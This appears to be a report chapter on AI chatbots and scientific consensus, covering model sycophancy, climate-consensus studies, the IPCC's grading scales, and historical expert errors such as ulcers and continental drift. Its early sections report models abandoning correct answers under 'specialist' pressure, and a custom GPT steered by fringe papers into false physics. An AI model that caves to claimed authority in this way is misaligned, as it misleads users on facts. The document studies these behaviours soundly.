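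Some movement would be reasonable if the World Health Organization really had announced such a trial. A model without web access has no way to find out whether it did. (Qi and Lerman also suggest that Llama may be susceptible to anti-establishment framing on topics that spread widely online. They didn't vary the framing, so this is a guess.)

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, isolated the effect of describing a dissenting assistant as an expert. They gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to contain the answer. After a model answered, they told it, without giving a reason, that either another assistant or one specialised in the field disagreed. GPT-4o-mini changed 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was a specialist.

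Changing an answer is good if the answer was wrong, so Tang and Lin worked out when revision pays. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of right answers the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers it changes. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)b − ah

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts out 90% right has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In one run, where the specialist added a two-sentence argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8%. It corrected 70% of its mistakes, which sounds impressive, but it also abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers and ended up 19.7 points worse off. Its ratio was about 2.5, and it needed more than 11.

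All five main models lost accuracy when a specialist disagreed with them, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so because they gave way to disagreement from anyone, not because of the specialist label. In a smaller run of 250 questions with newer models, specialist disagreement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points for GPT-5.6-terra and 4.8 for Grok-4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost no accuracy. Newer models can therefore still lose accuracy when a specialist disagrees, though 250 questions are too few to rank them.

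Goldman's arithmetic shows why most of these reversals were mistakes. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and an independent expert who is right 60% of the time disagrees. The model's odds should fall from 9:1 to 6:1, which still leaves it about 86% sure. It should switch only if the expert is more accurate than it is, and a label in a prompt is poor evidence of that. Under the expert-consensus rule, models should defer to agreement across a field, but these models deferred to one person whom the prompt called an expert.

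Small changes in the prompt can help. When Tang and Lin added "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist, Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. They also told models to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. Across three commercial models, this cut abandoned correct answers from 171 to 76, but the instruction helped much less when the specialist offered an argument.

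A harder case is a user who invents the consensus. In one of the scripts in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the user rejects a medical answer, claims that several leading experts agree with the user, and cites guidelines from an organisation that doesn't exist. A model that follows the expert-consensus rule could be misled, because the rule gives weight to this kind of claim. The model would need to check the claim against its existing knowledge of the field or search for the guidelines.

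A model that searches for information may give too much weight to whatever it finds. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on 107 contentious issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, such as gun control and whether golf is a sport. Each question was worded neutrally and came with no arguments, arguments for one side, a three-to-one mix or an even mix. All the models changed their stance on many issues. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time, but adding arguments to the prompt, even balanced ones, made such refusals far less common.

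Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. But they varied the balance of the arguments, not the standing of the people who made them, so the arguments alone may explain the effect. The issues were also matters of opinion, on which changing position is not a mistake. But if models respond the same way on scientific questions, a chatbot whose search returns three articles by dissenters and one by a mainstream researcher could present the dissenting view as the dominant one.

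### Fringe papers in physics

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tried to produce that outcome on purpose in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. Two physics professors on the team, both at Cardiff University, picked twenty papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts alternative theories, many of them written by qualified scientists in the style of ordinary physics papers. Ten were about gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that observatories first detected in 2015. The other ten were about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that matters throughout quantum physics and that no accepted theory explains.

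The team loaded each set into a custom version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, to avoid comparing them with mainstream work and to leave out references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and nobody had to retrain the model. The two physicists then marked answers from the custom version and from ordinary ChatGPT out of ten.

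On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. Some of the fringe version's errors would be hard for an outsider to notice, and the authors who weren't physicists could not tell the good answers from the bad without help. Asked whether the LIGO observatory has detected gravitational waves, the fringe version replied that LIGO has picked up genuine signals, but that these are best understood as waves in the vacuum rather than distortions of spacetime. On the fine-structure constant, it explained in detail how various authors derive the number from the golden ratio or from the packing of spheres. Ordinary ChatGPT correctly called the golden-ratio match a coincidence.

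Collins and colleagues argue more broadly that expertise includes knowing what to read and what not to read. Physicists learn this by talking to one another for years, and it lets them dismiss a fringe paper without going through its equations. Language models have never belonged to such a community. On this view, their answers usually match mainstream physics only because mainstream physics makes up most of the technical writing on the internet.

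The experiment doesn't really test that claim, because the team told the fringe version to trust the papers. A physicist given the same instructions might have written something similar. Ordinary ChatGPT, which nobody had told to distrust viXra, agreed with the physicists on almost everything. A fairer test would mix fringe and mainstream papers, remove the author and journal names, and ask a model which papers to ignore.

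Collins and colleagues did try some questions that require inside knowledge. They asked several models to write up the discovery of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole orbiting a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO could not identify a black hole that large because the signal's frequency would be too low. Only one or two models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, and none noticed the problem with LIGO. This is better support for the claim, though they acknowledge that few people would think of such a question.

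If their explanation is right, a chatbot follows expert consensus on topics where experts have written most of the text. That would fit Tiller's results, since hospitals and health agencies have published a great deal about vaccines and cancer, while magazines, influencers and supplement sellers write much of what people read about diet and fitness. It would also mean a determined group could change a chatbot's answers about a small field by publishing enough, even if it convinced no researchers.

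### What the answer keys leave out

Nearly all of these researchers decided which answers were right before they began. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, five raters with clinical nutrition training compared 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets with reference answers written in advance. Cheon chose climate change as the main subject because its consensus is well documented, and analysed questions about values separately. Tang and Lin dropped every question that the original experts had labelled "maybe" or "neutral". Triedman and Shmatikov had no answer key, so they measured how far a model's answers shifted, without judging whether the shift was justified.

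These choices make the tests easy to score, but they also reward certainty. A model that stated every majority view as proven fact would do well on most of the tests, even though it would mislead people about questions researchers still dispute. Anyone who wrote a one-line answer key on economic policy, AI risk or youth gender medicine would be taking a side.

Some researchers have begun to allow for uncertainty by using systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question and judge their quality. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave models summaries of studies and asked whether a treatment led to a higher outcome, a lower one or no difference. The models could also choose "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect". One prompt in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) instructs the model to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence looks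 weak or implausible. A model can lose marks for overconfidence in this format. But the answer key still comes from one team of reviewers, and another team might have judged the same studies differently.

Even a good answer key would miss some of what matters. For *Testing the Black Box* (2026), researchers simulated users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances to see whether health chatbots adjusted their answers to the person. They concluded that nobody yet has a reliable independent way to test this in ordinary use. Scoring for accuracy missed tone, framing and omissions, and a language model used to judge the answers might share the biases of the model that wrote them.

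Suppose 80% of specialists hold one view and 20% another. If an answer gives only the majority's reasons, every sentence in it can be accurate, but a reader would still think the specialists agree. To catch this, a tester would need to know the real split, perhaps from a poll like those by Vickers and colleagues, and check whether the answer conveys it.

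## Climate science: a measured consensus with open questions around it

A chatbot that follows the expert-consensus rule needs information on how far experts agree, which nobody has measured for most questions. Climate change is an exception because, since 2004, several teams have counted the papers or scientists supporting the view that humans are causing warming. Critics have scrutinized their methods. Climate scientists disagree about many other questions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their research, grades many of those claims separately.

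### Counting papers

The historian Naomi Oreskes made the first well-known count in 2004. American scientific societies had issued statements that humans were warming the planet, and she wanted to know whether these played down dissent among their members. She sorted 928 abstracts of papers published between 1993 and 2003. She counted 75% as accepting the consensus, at least implicitly, because they endorsed it outright, studied the impacts of climate change or proposed ways to limit it. The other 25% covered research methods or ancient climates and took no position, so none of the 928 disagreed with the consensus.

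Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, did the same on a larger scale, with 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it. They used a scale from 1 (an explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming) to 7 (an explicit statement that humans cause less than half of it). Raters at first disagreed on a third of the ratings, so they compared their reasons, and another person settled any remaining disagreements.

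Only 4,014 abstracts took a position. Of these, 3,896 endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it and 40 called the cause uncertain. Dividing 3,896 by 4,014 gives the famous 97%.

The volunteers accepted the consensus themselves, which could have biased their ratings, so Cook and colleagues asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. Only 14% of those they emailed replied, but their ratings gave almost the same figure, 97.2%.

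### The papers that take no position

The 97% leaves out 7,930 abstracts, two-thirds of the total, that don't mention the cause of warming. The same data give very different results depending on what happens to these papers:

- leaving them out gives 97.1% agreement
- counting them as failing to endorse gives 32.6%
- counting them as agreeing, because they raise no objection, gives 99.0%

The 32.6% figure is misleading. Geologists who write about an earthquake rarely say that they accept plate tectonics, so the same method would find no consensus on plate tectonics either. When authors rated their own climate papers, they classed more than half of those whose abstracts took no position as endorsing human-caused warming. But silence isn't strong evidence of agreement either. For example, a paper on measuring polar ice with radar gives little indication of what its authors think is causing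 the ice to melt.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, argued that papers taking no position on the cause of warming should count as agreeing that humans cause it. They thought it unlikely that researchers who doubted this would publish many studies of warming's impacts without ever raising the question of its cause. They also considered a clear rejection easier to identify objectively than an implied endorsement. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and removed 282 that weren't about climate. Four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical, which gives 99.85% agreement. Leaving out the papers that took no position, as Cook had done, gives 99.53%, so the choice made little difference by then.

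To find sceptical papers, software then picked out words common in the sceptical papers from Cook's study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and ranked all 88,125 papers by how often those words appeared. The top 1,000 included 28 sceptical papers. Most of those 28 would not have turned up under Cook's narrower search terms, which suggests that the earlier count missed some sceptical papers.

These counts establish less than people often claim. Of the 2,718 abstracts, only 19 stated outright that humans are the main cause of warming. Hundreds of others stated human-caused warming as fact or took it for granted, without saying how much of the warming humans caused.

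### Tol's objections

In the most detailed critique, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), the economist Richard Tol objected to the sample, the raters and the choice of papers. Cook's team had searched for "global climate change" and "global warming". When Tol dropped "global" from the first phrase, the number of results rose from 13,458 to 53,359. He could not tell which way the narrower search had biased the consensus estimate. He also noted that twelve of the volunteers had rated an average of 1,922 abstracts each and may have tired.

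Tol's most quoted number is 91%. He estimated from the raters' disagreements that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong, and corrected for these errors on the assumption that they followed the same pattern at every point on the scale. *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) showed that, because most of the papers stated no position, this correction moved 293 of them into the group that rejected human-caused warming, which originally had only 78 papers. In practice, when raters had disagreed about a paper that stated no position, it ended up as a rejection only 1.8% of the time. The 91% came from Tol's mistaken assumption. When Cook and colleagues used the pattern of errors that the raters actually made, they got 97% again, give or take a point.

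The reply did not address a better objection, which is that most of the papers were about the effects of warming or about policy, and an expert on carbon taxes is not an expert on what heats the atmosphere. Tol described the 97% as a vote of confidence from climate researchers in general in the smaller group who study causes. Goldman would call many of these researchers non-discriminating reflectors, because they repeat the finding without having checked it. When Tol kept only the papers on methods and ancient climates, agreement fell to about 93%. The objection was fair, but it makes little difference in the more recent sample drawn by Lynas and colleagues, where the same restriction leaves 216 papers that take a position, and 212 of them (98%) endorse human-caused warming.

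Tol never disputed the consensus itself, and wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct". In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he said that answers to his remaining questions about the raters would help establish Cook's study as the best available estimate. He also collected results from earlier surveys, which ranged from 7% to 100%. The 7% came from a subgroup that one survey picked out because its members were unconvinced.

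### Asking the scientists

Counting papers gives more weight to prolific authors and depends on what journals publish. Polling scientists gives each respondent equal weight, but the result depends on who is invited, and many won't reply.

Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, invited 10,929 geoscientists at universities and research institutes, and 2,780 replied. According to LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, 91.1% of those who answered the main question said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, a stronger claim than most of the abstracts made. Of the 153 people whose publications confirmed them as climate experts, all but two agreed (98.7%). Agreement was 100% among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years.

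The result therefore depends on who counts as a relevant expert. Under the 95% threshold that Vickers proposed, the claim fails if the experts are geoscientists and passes if they are climate researchers. A developer who wrote that threshold into a model's instructions would have to choose between the two groups. Climate researchers are the better choice here, because a specialist in volcanic rock has no particular reason to have studied the evidence. (Even the 91.1% is close to the 93.2% in Vickers's COVID-19 poll.)

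Agreement could rise with expertise because people who know more are more likely to be right, or because people who doubt human-caused warming stay out of the field. The poll can't rule out the second explanation, but a shift among economic geologists counts against it. They study ore and fuel deposits, and some have a professional stake in fossil fuels. In a similar survey in 2009, 47% of them said that humans were warming the planet. By 2019, 84.1% did.

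Lynas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which only 27% of US adults thought that almost all scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. Part of the gap between public perception and the scientific consensus comes from industry campaigns and false balance in the news, which later sections cover.

### How the IPCC grades its claims

These counts cover only the cause of warming. For other claims, the IPCC's reports are the best guide. The latest report on the physical science came out in 2021 and covers papers accepted by the end of January 2021. The IPCC has not yet published the next one.

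In the *Summary for Policymakers* of that report, Allan, Arias and colleagues call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Plain statements of fact like this one make up the settled part of the science. Most other findings come with a grade on one of two scales, and sometimes on both.

The IPCC's confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. On its likelihood scale, which expresses probabilities, "virtually certain" means 99–100%, "extremely likely" 95–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. These ranges are wider than everyday usage might suggest. If the IPCC called 30 findings "likely" and its grades were accurate, as many as ten of them could turn out to be false.

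| Claim | IPCC grade in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |
| Heavy rain has become more frequent and intense over most land areas with enough data | High confidence |
| Greenhouse gases are part of the reason why West African monsoon rain has increased since the 1980s | Medium confidence |
| Category 3–5 storms make up a larger share of tropical cyclones than they did forty years ago | Likely |
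| The total number of tropical cyclones shows a long-term trend | Low confidence |
| The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, will not collapse abruptly before 2100 | Medium confidence |

Climate sensitivity shows how the two scales work together. It is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. It has high confidence in the 2°C limit but only medium confidence in the 5°C limit, so severe warming is harder to rule out than mild warming.

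Regional rainfall is hard to predict because different kinds of pollution have opposite effects on it. Allan and colleagues report that greenhouse gases increased monsoon rain over South Asia, East Asia and West Africa during the twentieth century, while the cooling effect of tiny airborne particles from human activity reduced it. A forecast for one country therefore depends partly on how quickly factories and power stations cut their particle emissions.

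Even the core consensus includes some uncertainty about the amount of warming. The best estimate of human-caused warming up to the 2010s is 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8–1.3°C. A chatbot can say without qualification that humans have warmed the planet, but it should say "about" when it gives the amount.

Where the IPCC has low confidence in a human contribution to a regional change, its maps mark whether this is because studies disagree or because there are too few of them. If studies disagree, an Overton-style answer should set out the competing findings. If there are too few, it should say that nobody has enough data yet, because "experts disagree" would suggest a debate that isn't really happening.

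Open questions can also become settled. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* traces how the IPCC said in 2007 that human emissions were "very likely" behind most of the warming, raised this to "extremely likely" in 2013, and used the word "unequivocal" in 2021. The 2021 claim is slightly different, because it says that humans have warmed the planet, without the word "most". A model trained on thirty years of text, including all the earlier, more cautious versions, could repeat one of them as the current view.

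### One question with two kinds of claim

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Is climate change real, and is it why we get so many more hurricanes now?" The first half is about the core. The second half contains two frontier claims, that hurricanes have become more numerous and that warming is the reason. A good answer might be:

> Yes. The planet is warming, and humans are the cause. It's less clear whether hurricanes have become more common, because the older records aren't good enough to show a long-term trend in the worldwide number. The strongest storms probably make up a larger share of the total than they did forty years ago. Warming also makes hurricanes rainier, which can make flooding worse.

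An AI answer can wrongly present open questions as being as certain as the core findings, as in "Scientists overwhelmingly agree that climate change is causing more hurricanes." There is no such consensus, and a sceptical user who looks up the IPCC's report and finds "low confidence" may wonder what else the chatbot has exaggerated. People make the same mistake when they cite the 97% figure in support of a carbon tax. That figure measures agreement about the cause of warming, and the choice of policy also depends on values.

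The opposite error is to treat doubt about open questions as doubt about settled findings. An example is "Scientists are still debating how climate change affects hurricanes, so the human influence on climate remains uncertain." Scientists are debating the effect on hurricanes, but the conclusion about human influence is false. A subtler version of the error treats uncertainty as good news. A climate sensitivity of 2°C would make warming easier to live with than the best estimate suggests, but 5°C would make it much worse, so the wide range is not reassuring.

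"Low confidence in a trend" means that the records can't settle whether there is one, and later data could show a rise or a fall. Reporting it as "no trend" is another easy mistake.

The proportional form of the rule works well for the measured consensus. If 0.15% of papers are sceptical, sceptics would get less than half a word of a 300-word answer, so in practice a chatbot would leave them out unless the user asks about them. The rule works less well for the open questions, because the IPCC's grades don't measure what share of scientists holds each view. A chatbot would do better to state the grade in plain words than to guess at a percentage.

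### High-temperature superconductivity

In some fields, the central question is still open. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, usually only when they are extremely cold. The standard theory, in which vibrations of the crystal pull electrons into pairs, doesn't explain why some materials superconduct at much higher temperatures. Physicists have proposed many other mechanisms since the late 1980s but still don't agree on one.

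In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to map this disagreement. They collected about 180,000 papers published since 1950 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, or nearly 18,000. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine mechanisms. Only 5,446 papers (about 30%) supported any of them, which is close to the share of climate abstracts that took a position on the cause of warming. These papers gave some support to an average of 1.8 mechanisms each.

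The best-supported mechanism varied by material. Work on cuprates, the copper-based materials that started the debate, pushed the field towards magnetic explanations, while the discovery of magnesium diboride in the early 2000s strengthened the case for crystal vibrations. Vibrations were the dominant explanation until cuprates were discovered, and several mechanisms have competed since. If someone asks a chatbot what causes high-temperature superconductivity, it should explain that the answer depends on the material and give the main candidates for each. Counting support across all materials would mostly measure opinion about cuprates, because more papers study them than any other family.

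The result also depends on how much each paper counts. When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and to newer techniques, support shifted from some mechanisms to others. In a divided field, the choice of weights can change which view looks dominant.

Language models could help estimate consensus on questions that nobody has polled, because they can read far more papers than Cook's volunteers could. But the method needs more testing. Cheng and colleagues checked the stability of its scores on just 50 papers, using only OpenAI's models, and the scores varied most when they switched models. Stable scores can also be wrong in the same way every time. The system can't fully separate what a paper found from how its authors interpreted it, or tell whether a citation supports or criticises the work it cites. The researchers say that complete agreement on how to read this literature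 is hard to reach, even within their own team.

### The Department of Energy's review

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers chosen by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. They were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for criticising mainstream conclusions about climate change. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for regulating emissions from cars.

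The five did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that climate models exaggerate future warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that the economic damage may be smaller than people think. Some of this is close to what the IPCC says, for example about the number of hurricanes. But they repeatedly used open questions to support a reassuring conclusion, which is the second of the two errors above.

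More than 85 climate scientists published a long rebuttal. In September 2025, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published their own assessment of the evidence. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the case for it had become stronger.

By then the department had disbanded the group, after environmental organisations sued over how the group was set up. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views. The EPA repealed its finding the following month anyway. It relied mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow it to regulate emissions to address global climate change. Environmental and health groups challenged the repeal in court.

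A chatbot that treated government publications as the consensus would have had to change its answers in July 2025, although the research had not changed. The review's five authors have relevant qualifications, so a layperson who looked only at their degrees and publications would have had little reason to dismiss them. The counts and polls are more useful here, because they show how few others in the field reject the core findings. On open questions, the review's arguments deserve the same hearing as anyone else's. If a user asks about the review, the chatbot should say who wrote it and who chose them, and explain where its claims differ from the National Academies' assessment.

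## Peptic ulcers and continental drift: when the experts were wrong

Climate researchers are right about human-caused warming, so an assistant that repeats their consensus gives a correct answer. Critics of the expert-consensus rule often cite two cases instead in which the experts were wrong. In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on too much acid, when the usual cause was an infection. For about forty years, most American geologists denied that continents move.

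Historians have found that the experts in both cases, especially the ulcer case, had better reasons for doubt than the popular stories suggest. In those stories, a lone genius has the proof and stubborn experts refuse to look at it.

### From acid to bacteria

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In the early twentieth century, doctors blamed stress and diet, and prescribed bed rest and bland food. Later they blamed acid, and from the 1970s they could prescribe cimetidine (Tagamet) and ranitidine (Zantac), which cut acid production and healed most ulcers. Doctors knew that the ulcers often came back once patients stopped taking the drugs.

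In 1979, Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes how luck helped them grow the bacteria. About thirty attempts failed, and the laboratory threw the dishes away after two days. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, staff left a dish in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

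That year the pair also examined samples from 100 patients. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and so did 77% of those with stomach ulcers, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*. Marshall concluded that it probably caused ulcers. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected his paper for its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submitted. *The Lancet* published the pair's first reports that year and the full study in 1984.

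Microbiologists traditionally blame a microbe for a disease only if it is always present in the diseased tissue, can be grown by itself, and then causes the disease in a healthy animal. Marshall failed to infect pigs, so in 1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria. About a week later he was vomiting and had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Mathieson (2022), in *Digesting the history of stomach ulcers and how science makes progress*, writes that Marshall recovered after taking antibiotics, whereas Thagard reports that the gastritis cleared up without treatment. Either way, the experiment showed that the bacterium causes gastritis. Marshall never developed an ulcer, and most infected people never do.

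Treatment trials provided much stronger evidence. Marshall, Warren and colleagues published one in 1988. They gave 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers either cimetidine or bismuth, a stomach remedy that also harms the bacterium. Each patient also took either an antibiotic or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers came back in 84% of the patients who still had the infection and 21% of those who had lost it. Critics replied that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way. It also darkens stools, so patients could tell what they were taking. In 1993, an Austrian team reported a trial with two antibiotics and no bismuth. Ulcers returned in about 85% of the patients who took only ranitidine and in fewer than 10% of those who also took the antibiotics.

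In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of specialists who had taken no public position on the question to weigh the evidence. The panel recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient with the infection but was more careful about the cause. NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) says the infection "appears to play an important contributory role", but that causation was hard to establish because so few infected people get ulcers. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

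Thagard argues that doctors in 1983 had sensible grounds for rejecting the bacterial theory. The view that acid caused ulcers explained why acid-reducing drugs worked. Doctors believed the stomach was sterile, so contamination seemed a likelier source of Warren's bacteria, and nobody had yet run a controlled trial of antibiotics. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought he was a madman, but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. Most researchers changed their minds within about ten years, as the trial results came in, although Marshall had come to expect that the theory would have to wait for a new generation of gastroenterologists.

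Money may have slowed the research a little. The makers of Tagamet and Zantac didn't fight the new theory, but no company stood to earn much by proving that cheap generic antibiotics worked, so researchers had to find most of their funding elsewhere.

### What an assistant would have told ulcer patients

Nobody polled doctors about ulcers at the time, so the answers below are guesses at what the excluding and proportional forms of the rule would have produced.

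| Year | Excluding form | Proportional form |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Excess acid causes ulcers, and acid-reducing drugs treat them | The same, with at most a few words about bacteria |
| 1990 | Probably acid and bacteria as rival explanations | Mostly acid, with a sizeable passage on bacteria and the 1988 trial |
| 1996 | Bacteria cause most ulcers, and antibiotics cure them | The same, with a few words about the remaining doubters |

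In 1984, an answer about ulcers that left out the bacteria would have done limited harm, because nobody had shown that killing them helped. An assistant that accepted the bacterial theory at once could also have done harm, because it might well have suggested a single antibiotic. An NIH panel later strongly discouraged one-drug treatments because they promote antibiotic resistance.

The mistake harmed patients who still had ulcers after trial results began to appear. Some ulcers bleed, and some patients died. Based on the 1988 figures, clearing the infection would have spared about 63 in every 100 infected patients a relapse within a year. This is a rough estimate because it compares patients who lost the infection with patients who kept it, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

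An assistant's answers would also have depended on which experts it followed. Microbiologists took the bacterium seriously before gastroenterologists did, and in 1996 many practising doctors were still prescribing acid-reducing drugs alone. An assistant that inferred the consensus from prescriptions would have accepted the bacterial explanation years later than one that followed the researchers.

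### Wegener's moving continents

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. As evidence, he pointed out in a 1915 book that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, that similar fossils and rocks are found on opposite sides of oceans, and that many places show traces of climates that don't suit their present latitude.

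Geologists needed a new theory at the time. They had explained mountains as wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth, but the folding they measured in the Alps would have required an impossible amount of shrinkage. Physicists had also discovered that radioactive rocks heat the Earth from inside. The physicist Trefil notes that Germans widely debated Wegener's book, which theoretical geophysicists generally supported and hard-rock geologists generally opposed.

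Many Americans scorned continental drift. Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) quotes the geologist Bailey Willis, who called the theory a fairy tale, and Ralph Chaney, an expert on fossil plants, who mocked Wegener's work on ancient climates, apparently unaware that Wegener had co-written the main textbook on them. Historians often say that American opinion turned against Wegener at a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists. *American Intransigence* (2007), a history of the debate, disputes this, arguing that Americans had already discussed drift at length and that the symposium papers weren't strong enough to justify rejecting it.

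In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes points out that geologists proposed and debated several mechanisms for drift, and she rejects as false the usual explanation that they dismissed the theory because nobody knew what force could move a continent. Trefil does list the lack of a known force among the main objections of the time, and the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. But the British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that radioactive heat makes the rock beneath the crust circulate slowly, dragging the continents along. Many geologists read his papers and thought he had found the cause, and a version of his idea is now standard. American opposition continued anyway. A missing mechanism also can't explain why Europeans were more receptive than Americans, the contrast at the centre of Oreskes's *The Rejection of Continental Drift*.

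Oreskes argues that American geologists opposed continental drift because of commitments they had made before they heard of Wegener. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have chosen one and then looked for support. They inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that the past resembled the present, which would be risky if continents moved. They also had a theory that mountains stand high because the crust varies in density, and it predicted gravity measurements across the United States very precisely. If continents had collided, the crust should vary in thickness instead, so accepting drift would have meant giving up that theory.

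In 1933, Willis and a colleague attributed the matching fossils to narrow land bridges that had since sunk. They had no evidence for most of these bridges apart from the fossils, but the idea became popular in North America. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a comprehensive case for drift in 1937, but his case had little effect there.

The question reopened in the 1950s, when British geophysicists studying the magnetism of old rocks found signs that the continents had moved. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and proposed that the sea floor spreads apart at mid-ocean ridges and sinks at deep trenches. Other researchers saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock with opposite magnetism. By 1966, data from sea-floor surveys that the US Navy had funded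 for military reasons had confirmed the stripes. Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, followed in 1967–68 and unified the earth sciences within a few years.

### Drift in 1926, 1940 and 1968

Suppose someone had asked an assistant in 1926 whether continents move. If it had counted only American geologists and used the excluding form, it would probably have answered no and left Wegener out. If it had counted geologists worldwide, it would have had to include him. With the proportional form, it would have given him a line or two when counting only Americans and more when counting geologists worldwide.

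By 1940 the answers would hardly have changed, except that an assistant could by then have explained the fossils with land bridges. In the American version, even the proportional form of the test would have given land bridges more space than drift, because it allots space by the number of supporters, regardless of their evidence.

In 1968, an AI following the excluding form would have had to present both views, while one following the proportional form would probably have favoured the view that continents move. A few years later, both would have treated the idea of fixed continents as the fringe view.

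Wrong answers about drift hurt far fewer people than wrong answers about ulcers. They probably did the most harm to geology students, especially American students, who might have worked on the problem but learned that it wasn't worth their time. It is hard to say how much sooner they would have solved it, since the decisive data came from sea-floor surveys after the Second World War.

### How often established practices fail

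People remember ulcers and continental drift partly because such complete reversals are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) has better numbers for medicine, drawn from ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) found it no better than a lesser treatment, 138 (38.0%) found it better, and the rest were inconclusive.

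A larger study found a lower rate. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%, in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. Many of the trials tested new treatments, though. Among the 1,644 that tested established practices, the rate was 24%. The equivalent figure in cancer journals was 13%, based on the 64 reversals in 495 trials counted in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*.

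One of the 396 reversals concerned tight stockings meant to prevent blood clots after a stroke. National guidelines recommended them despite little trial evidence for patients who had just had a stroke. When researchers tested them on about 2,500 such patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings got clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more side effects.

Researchers mostly test practices that someone already doubts, so the 40% doesn't show that experts are wrong almost half the time when they agree. Nobody runs a trial to check whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, for example. Journals may also prefer surprising results.

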